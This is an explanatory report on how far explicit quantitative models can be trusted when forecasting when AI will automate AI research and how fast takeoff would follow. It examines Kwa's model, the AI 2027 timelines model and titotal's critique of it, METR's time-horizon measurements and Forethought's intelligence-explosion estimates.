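# How far explicit quantitative models can be trusted in AI safety strategy and grantmaking

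## What are these models, and what decisions rest on them?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of its planning depends on things nobody has yet observed: when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, how fast it will improve after that, and what a law or a grant would change. Some forecasters estimate these from judgement alone. Others build explicit quantitative models, in which they state their assumptions as equations and numbers and a computer works out what follows. The history accompanying *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the practice back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec based a prediction of human-level AI by 2010 on the computing power of the brain. He later moved the date to 2040.

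Large sums now depend partly on such forecasts. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, partly because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. The post bases that view on fast technical progress, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using AI, rather than on any single model. The funder had earlier offered a prize for arguments that might change its views on timing and risk, and Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that it drew 135 entries.

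### Three kinds of model

A timelines model forecasts when AI will reach a specified level of ability, which affects whether to fund quick technical work or long training programmes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, rates outreach to school and college students as much less valuable if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques look most valuable in the early case.

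A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new AI system to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a takeoff model to estimate the delay this would cause, and recommended a longer wait.

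An intervention-value model estimates what a policy, programme or grant would achieve, often per dollar. It helps a funder choose between grants or a researcher decide which scenario to prepare for.

People often conflate timelines and takeoff, but short timelines don't imply a fast takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. The same evidence can also be stronger for one than for the other. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then feed on itself until it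 reaches superintelligence.

Forecasts like these enter a decision through expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training programme adds 100 useful researchers if advanced AI arrives in 2035 and none if it arrives in 2027, while a quick technical project is worth 50 researchers either way. If a timelines model gives 2027 a 30% chance, the programme's expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70, so it is the better choice. At 50% the two are equal, and at 60% the programme's value falls to 40, so the project is better.

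Forethought's own calculation also multiplies the reduction in the risk that AI seizes control by how good the future would be if it didn't. Forethought puts the value of that future 30–50% higher if AI automates AI research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027. So a person who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start now meet this condition, but thinks that funders, who need time to spend large sums well, probably do not. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is, which the reader has to get from a timelines model.

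### From inputs to a forecast

Two quantities recur in these models. The first is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each AI about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) warns that this figure is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public AI systems are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research,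 and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

The other quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company has 2.6 times as much computing power as a year ago, and its algorithms need only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 13-fold.

Those two growth rates come from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which is small enough to show how the parts fit. Its author, Thomas Kwa, built it in about 15 hours as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters in place of 33. The main equation is

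growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of the software, C is computing power, L is human labour, and C × S is effective compute. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f. Dividing L by 1 − f reflects people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. This creates a feedback loop in which more effective compute automates more tasks, which frees labour to improve the software, which adds to effective compute.

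Nobody knows the right value for most of the inputs, so Kwa gives them ranges. He calls the assumptions "basically educated guesses". He estimates that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that raising the share from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between about 4.5 and 67.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns these ranges into a forecast. In each run, the computer picks a random value for each input, with middling values more likely than extreme ones, then runs the equations forward and records the year in which f passes 99%. The recorded years from many runs form an output distribution. Its median, the year by which f has passed 99% in half of the runs, is 2032 in this model.

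The spread of those years reflects doubt about the inputs. It contains no doubt about the equations, which are the same in every run.

### Parameters and structure

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing which numbers to put into a model's equations, assuming the equations are right. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations, causes or definitions the model should contain. A small invented example shows why an analysis can account well for parameter uncertainty without addressing structural uncertainty.

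Suppose the best AI system scored 10, 12, 14, 17 and 20 points on an open-ended test in five successive years. One forecaster fits a straight line to these scores, another fits a curve that grows by a constant percentage each year, and both extend their fit to year 15.

| Fit | Largest miss on the five scores | Forecast for year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, best slope (2.5 points a year) | 0.6 | 45 |
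| Straight line, slope at either end of its 95% range (2.0 and 3.0) | 1.4 | 39 and 50 |
| Curve, growth of 19% a year | 0.2 | 114 |

If each score could be a point too high or too low, the five scores don't settle whether the line or the curve is right. Yet the error bars on the line's slope give a forecast range of 39 to 50, while the curve forecasts 114. To reach 114, a line through the middle of the data would have to climb by about 8 points a year, and it would then miss the first score by 12 points. However carefully the forecaster using the line measures its slope, the reported range will leave out the curve's forecast.

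Real failures are harder to diagnose. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%, even with the most aggressive set of inputs. They treated this as a sign that the model was wrong, although events with a 4% chance do happen. They looked for the fault in both the parameters and the structure, but came to no strong conclusion.

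### What sensitivity analysis can test

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output moves when an input or an assumption changes. The simplest way is to change one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. The results are easy to read, but this method can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The alternative is to vary all the inputs together, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and see which ones are associated with early or late dates.

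Kwa takes an intermediate approach. He fixes one input at a series of values, draws the rest at random, and plots the median year. The median depends most on the exponent β and on how slowly automation rises with effective compute. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. A slower rise in automation moves it to 2036 on its own only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa concludes that dates later than 2036 would require both a high β and a slow rise in automation.

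When all the inputs vary at once, the modeler must also decide whether they vary independently. Kwa draws his independently. The AI Futures Project links the inputs for progress in coding to those for progress in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, so simulations with early automation also tend to have a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, doubts that this link is right.

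Neither method can test an assumption that no input represents. Kwa's model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, and no setting of its eight parameters can add it. Similarly, changing the slope of the straight line cannot make it curve. Sometimes a modeller can turn such an assumption into an input. The AI Futures Model, for example, has an input that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing that input alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. (The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) Sensitivity analysis can then show how much the assumption matters, but only if someone has thought to include it.

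### Where structure enters

The most visible structural choice is the shape of a trend, but modelers also choose which causes to include. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 left out the automation of chip design and chip production. Largely for this reason, Lifland, one of its makers, raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years by hand, from the model's 43% to 60%.

The models also differ in how they combine inputs. Kwa multiplies labour by computing power, so doubling computing power always helps by the same proportion, however few researchers there are. In the AI Futures Model the two are slight complements, so extra computing power without extra researchers eventually stops helping. The difference would be large with unlimited computing power, but Kwa argues that it hardly affects his dates, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over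 the period.

Definitions can matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Most readers would think these were nearly the same event. Takeoff, the period from "AGI" to "superintelligence", has the same problem because, as Cotra points out, both terms are vague. She prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the world, such as how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in one calendar year.

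A forecast depends on assumptions, and the people making it do not always agree on them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they had not been clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary notes implied they were forecasting what would actually happen, while some of them had been assuming no slowdown. They now assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies do slow AI down, a funder who reads such a date as a plain prediction will expect AI too early. Some of the funder's own grants may be meant to cause such a slowdown.

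### Robust decisions

Models with this many contestable choices can still be useful for planning, because many decisions do not depend on the exact number. A decision is "robust" here if it stays the same under different reasonable assumptions, even if the number changes. In the invented example, the training programme beats the quick project whenever the chance of arrival in 2027 is below 50%. The funder should therefore make the same grant whether a model puts that chance at 10% or 45%, even though those estimates are far apart. But moving from 48% to 52% would change the choice of grant.

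People can disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Robust decision making, a method that tests strategies across many simulated futures, is one way to handle that disagreement. Coefficient Giving makes a more informal claim of robustness when it judges most of its work worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. One of its teams plans specifically for arrival within a few years, and the others hedge across possible dates. The funder gives no calculation for this judgement, so an outsider cannot tell which grants would no longer be worth making if the expected date changed. Forethought says some research aimed at an early arrival could be robust because it also builds a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if AI comes later. It adds that some work for later dates loses value if delayed, so a funder who holds back a slow programme until the date is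 clearer may leave it too little time to produce results.

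## How much do forecasts of AI's arrival change with the model's structure?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a leading company fully automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence within about a year. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a timelines model to go with it. The model is small, its code is public and a critic has examined it closely, so readers can see how much the forecast date depends on a single choice of curve.

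Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had introduced a month earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that AI could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes about 80% of the time. Each chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and a simulation estimated when the trend would reach it. They then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total because AI would be helping with the research.

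### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters estimate that the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. In the model's "superexponential" case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland gives the weights as 45% for exponential growth, 45% for superexponential and 10% for slower than exponential.

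The superexponential rule has a simple formula. The time taken by n doublings is

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

where T0 is the length of the first doubling and a is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so t approaches T0/a and never passes it. With T0 at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, that limit is 45 months, and at that point the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not appear in T0/a. An AI that starts at 15 minutes and one that starts at 15 hours reach infinity on the same day.

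Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months (250 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year), while Lifland thought it would need 10 working years (20,000 hours). The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold from a horizon of 15 minutes, before allowing for AI speeding up research. The last row was added for comparison.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
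|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |

On the exponential curve, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the forecast by 28 months. On the superexponential curve it changes the forecast by 8 months, and raising the threshold to 1,000 years adds only 4 more. In a sensitivity analysis that assumed the superexponential rule, the threshold would hardly seem to matter, but that conclusion holds only if the rule is correct. Under that rule, *a* matters much more, and the published model gave no range for it. Halving *a* to 5% moves the infinity point from 45 months to 90.

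The model gives earlier dates than the table because it allows for AI-assisted research. With Lifland's median inputs, the AI Futures Project gets January 2027 from the superexponential curve and September 2028 from the exponential one.

### What the critic found

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model's structure was a bigger problem than its inputs. Some of the evidence came from a Reddit user, who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

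The formula explains most of this. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. At the central values, these doublings add 161 months to an exponential run but at most 16 months to a superexponential one. The exponential runs therefore gave much later dates, which moved the median later, while the dates from the superexponential runs changed little.

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's time-horizon measurements and found a negligible difference in fit, although their forecasts for 2030 differ greatly. Each curve has three adjustable parameters. The superexponential curve, whose first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later one 8.4% less time than the last, gives an infinite horizon by 2030. The other accelerates smoothly without ever reaching infinity and gives a horizon of a few months by the same date. There were only 11 data points, and the full model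 has nine or more parameters.

The critique then extends the exercise to six curves, each with some argument for why it suits the data. Two of them count only recent measurements, on the grounds that the early ones are unreliable or belong to a slower era. These are the dates at which each curve crosses the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | 1.5 working months | 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
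| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential rule, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the fast rate of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Smooth acceleration without an infinity point | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

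None of the six is titotal's own forecast, and they are not meant to be equally likely. They show that the measurements available in mid-2025 were compatible both with AI arriving the following year and with it never arriving.

Other objections concerned the code. The model multiplied the pace of research by a factor that rose as AI improved, from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder in Lifland's version. titotal ran this equation backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down that year. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024. The factor also meant that the "exponential" case was not exponential in calendar time, because faster research shortened each successive doubling in that case too.

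The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with the date at which AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. They described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had set by judgement. They had also guessed the curve's ceiling. When the ceiling was fitted to the data instead, the curve had almost stopped rising and the superhuman coder never arrived. Titotal didn't believe that result either, and used it to show that early data from an S-curve can't be used to predict where it will flatten. The choice between exponential and superexponential growth made less difference in this method, because the method used the horizon trend only up to about 100 hours. Beyond that, it added a series of delays, which the forecasters had also estimated by judgement.

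### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points. The equation for the pace of research contained a bug. Lifland had wanted the *gain* over unaided research to grow by equal proportions, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied this growth to the whole multiplier. As a result, halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug delays the median by 9 months and removes the impossible value for 2022. The group also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. A graph it had circulated widely did not come from the model and had its own bug.

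Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and making a few smaller improvements moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift in the median involved hardly any new evidence about AI. The group regards revisions of this size as normal in a young field and points out that 30% is still a lot. Lifland had also allowed for mistakes he couldn't see, and his overall median at publication was 2030, well after the model's.

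The reply to the 15-nanosecond test is that it should have changed the doubling time as well as the starting horizon. If doublings get faster as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon must also have much longer doublings. Under the 10% rule, the doubling 36 steps before a 4.5-month one takes about 16 years, which puts the infinity point about 163 years away. This removes the absurd result, but it also rules out a simple sensitivity analysis that varies the starting horizon and the doubling time one at a time.

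The group kept superexponential growth and said it should have given it more than 45% weight. Its main argument is that if an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, there is probably no length at which its success rate drops below 80%, so its time horizon is by definition infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, the trend must at some point rise faster than exponentially. METR made the same argument in its own paper. The group concedes that even a superintelligence might succeed less than 80% of the time on extremely long tasks, but thinks this less likely.

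The other argument is that longer tasks depend more on skills that tasks have in common, and progress on those skills should come faster. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and the ability to notice and correct mistakes, which help with almost everything. Titotal expected the opposite for current AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

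The argument from infinity is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't establish whether the bend comes before the threshold, and the date depends on that. Growth could stay close to exponential until the horizon reached ten years and only then shoot up. The group calls this conceivable but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely.

The 10% figure has even less evidence behind it. Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without checking what his answers implied for the model. His estimates for jumps of hours and jumps of weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while those for weeks and years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the formula above puts the infinity point at 64 months for a constant 7% and at 15 months for a constant 30%. He kept a single constant rate for simplicity, with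 a median of 8%.

By the time of his AXRP interview, Lifland had raised his weight on superexponential growth to 90%. He said that the method's biggest limitations were perhaps the difficulty of setting the shape of that growth and the wide disagreement about the threshold. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth doesn't depend much on the past data. New measurements of the trend will therefore do little to settle whether he is right, at least until horizons are very long.

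### Four revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extends METR's trend to a threshold, now for the automated coder, but the horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, so it grows more slowly if investment slows. The simulation starts in 2012, so the forecasters can compare it with what happened. The rebuild moved the group's medians for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later, and the group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

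Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He still felt intuitively that full coding automation was less than five years away.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The equations stayed much the same. METR had released a new version of its task set and results for new AI systems, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland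 attributed part of the remaining two-year gap between their forecasts to some of the inputs, and much of the rest to different "vibes" about how fast coding agents were improving.

The August 2026 update added two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive without using time horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift because the level that corresponds to an automated coder is much easier to determine. The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated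 coder arrives in about May 2028.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, which is what the full model implies, adds less than 4 months, so today's uplift matters more. A METR study found values as low as 1.04, although METR thought the result was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting the sum at 1.04 gives 44 months, and starting it at 4 gives 13. The uncertainty has moved from the properties of some future AI to today's uplift, which researchers can at least measure.

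All three approaches gave similar dates. The group's forecast is a weighted mixture of them, and its medians moved only slightly earlier. So a large change in structure does not always change the date much. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three approaches, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards confirming what they already believed.

The same update revised the score of the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February and raised it to about 75% in July. The August figure was 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. The February score also depended on the averaging method, with 58–66% from averaging over categories of prediction and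 75% or 84% from averaging over individual predictions. At a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the scenario's steepest acceleration comes in 2027, so a good score for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about that acceleration.

The August dates also all assume that nobody slows AI down. Only some of the forecasters had assumed this before, so some of the difference between an August date and an earlier one may come from the added assumption.

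The latest revision, in November 2026, followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before the assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without such an AI, which makes it a later milestone than the automated coder. After reading the assessment, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

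Lifland and colleagues got a date from their own model by keeping its equations and discarding every simulation that did not reproduce the speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, so the same news led to dates more than a year apart, depending on the model. The February date deserves less trust than the simpler ones because it rests on the few simulations that matched a speed-up to which the model had given a very low probability. Discarding the other simulations also does not correct any errors in the model's equations.

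### What the measurements can bear

All these forecasts rely on METR's measurements, which also depend on choices. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public AI systems had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with David Rein of METR, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The two fastest of titotal's six curves required an 80% horizon of 250 hours by mid-2026. Since an 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one, the 27-hour figure rules out both curves, at least for public systems.

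METR has changed its tasks more than once. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that the estimated rate of progress then became much faster than METR's earlier figure of one doubling every 7 months. The change in tasks accounts for some of that increase but not all of it, because new AI systems were also improving quickly. By the spring the best systems had nearly exhausted the task set, and METR had to write harder tasks to keep measuring them.

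Results were weaker on the November tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't translate directly into the research horizon that the forecasts require.

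The required success rate matters as much as the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. That gap is larger than the one between Lifland's threshold and Jurkovic's.

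Fitting a curve creates further problems. In its original paper, METR chose not to fit anything more complex than an exponential, and warned that the fast growth of 2024–25 might be a one-off gain from new training methods. Kokotajlo, who relies on the trend, points out that the people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. He adds that an AI can improve at some tasks and still get a shorter horizon, because of how the S-shaped curve fits the results. He guesses that neither flaw matters much in practice.

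METR's assessment of Anthropic has similar weaknesses. Using an index that combines many tests, METR's central estimate was that the company's AI was improving 1.9 times as fast as before. But 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account of the assessment, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If that share applies across the whole range, AI sped up progress by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.5, and the low end would give little reason to bring any forecast forward. Outsiders can't check which assumption is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

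Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons based on METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, a forecaster using an exponential curve could correct for a factor of 33 by adding 18 months, the time about five doublings take at the current rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Naam's METR-based figures are partly estimates from an index of other benchmarks, and five months is a short period for measuring a growth rate.

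### Structure and data

The effect of the model's structure is easiest to isolate in the December 2025 rebuild, because the AI Futures Project itself broke down the resulting delay in its forecast. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the model | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
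| Smaller benefit from AI-assisted research before full automation | about 2 years | Structure, and partly the bug |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | about 1 year | Structure |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year | Inputs |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | about 1 year | Inputs |

About three of the five years came from changing the equations, and only about 0.6 of a year came from seeing AI progress more slowly than the old model predicted. The largest item includes the correction of an oversight. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so doubling the pace of research would double the growth rate forever, and the group says it hadn't realised it was assuming this.

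Since then, most of the change in the forecasts has come from data. Faster measured progress moved both forecasters' medians about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the move in November. Some of what counts as data here is judgement, such as Kokotajlo's lower threshold, and some depends on METR's choice of tasks.

Older models also show how far inputs alone can move a date. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its median was 2050. Davidson's 2023 model estimated the requirement the same way but added AI's contribution to its own development, which gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer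 figures gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new inputs moved Davidson's date by roughly a decade, about as much as the difference between his original date and Cotra's.

The two kinds of change also interact. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth in the AI Futures Model moved his forecast for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a shorter doubling time of about 4 months, the forecast moved up to 2030, which cancelled most of the delay.

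The shape of the curve matters less as the measured horizon gets closer to the threshold. In April 2025, the choice between the two curves changed the forecast by 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 36 at Lifland's. If the calculation instead starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, and ignores the difference between 50% and 80% success, exponential growth reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 working months in 12 months and superexponential growth reaches it in 10. For Lifland's threshold of ten working years, the figures are 34 months and 23. A forecaster who shares Jurkovic's view of what a superhuman coder needs can now largely ignore the choice of curve, but it still changes the forecast by almost a year for one who shares Lifland's.

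## How much do forecasts of takeoff speed change with the model's structure?

A forecast date for the automated coder does not settle how fast AI will improve afterwards. Once AI does the research, better software allows more research, because the same chips can run more copies of an AI or a more capable one. But improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Forecasters use takeoff models to estimate which effect is stronger. Most of these models hold computing power fixed, because a company can use better software immediately but has to wait years for new chips and data centres. If progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, the boost that AI gives to research gradually fades.

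### When progress feeds itself

Most takeoff models use a version of the equation in Kwa's timelines model. With all the inputs to research combined into one quantity, R, it reads

growth of S = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here a is a constant, and growth means the amount added per year. As before, S is software quality and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research input doubles.

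When AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to S. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose there is no penalty for parallel work, so λ is 1, and the first doubling takes three months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 19 months. At r = 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take just over six years.

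Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In their simulations, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. This immediately multiplies the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The pace then rises or falls depending on r, which shrinks as software approaches a limit. They find a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years' progress would.

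Their median estimate of the exponent called λ above is 0.3, because the exponent accounts for both duplicated effort and research's need for computing power as well as labour. To show how much this matters, the table gives the time for ten doublings as a multiple of the time for the first, assuming r stays constant.

| r | Exponent of 1 (no penalty) | Exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17,900 | 59 |
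| 0.8 | 25 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

With no penalty, ten doublings take four times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2. With Forethought's exponent, they take only 1.5 times as long, so whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less over those ten doublings than the size of the initial boost, which varies by a factor of 16.

### Where the value of r comes from

Forethought starts from data on computer vision, which give an r of 1.4. It doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, which it judges to be worth more than extra copies. It raises the figure to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns get worse as software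 nears its limits.

Each of these steps is a judgement about something the equation leaves out, so much of the structural uncertainty is hidden in a single input. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give an r of about 0.6. Forethought checks this by estimating r for efficiency gains alone, gets 1 to 2, and concludes that a value above 1 is still fairly likely. But the check omits the last three reductions, which cut the main estimate by 70%. The same 70% cut would lower the check's range to 0.3 to 0.6.

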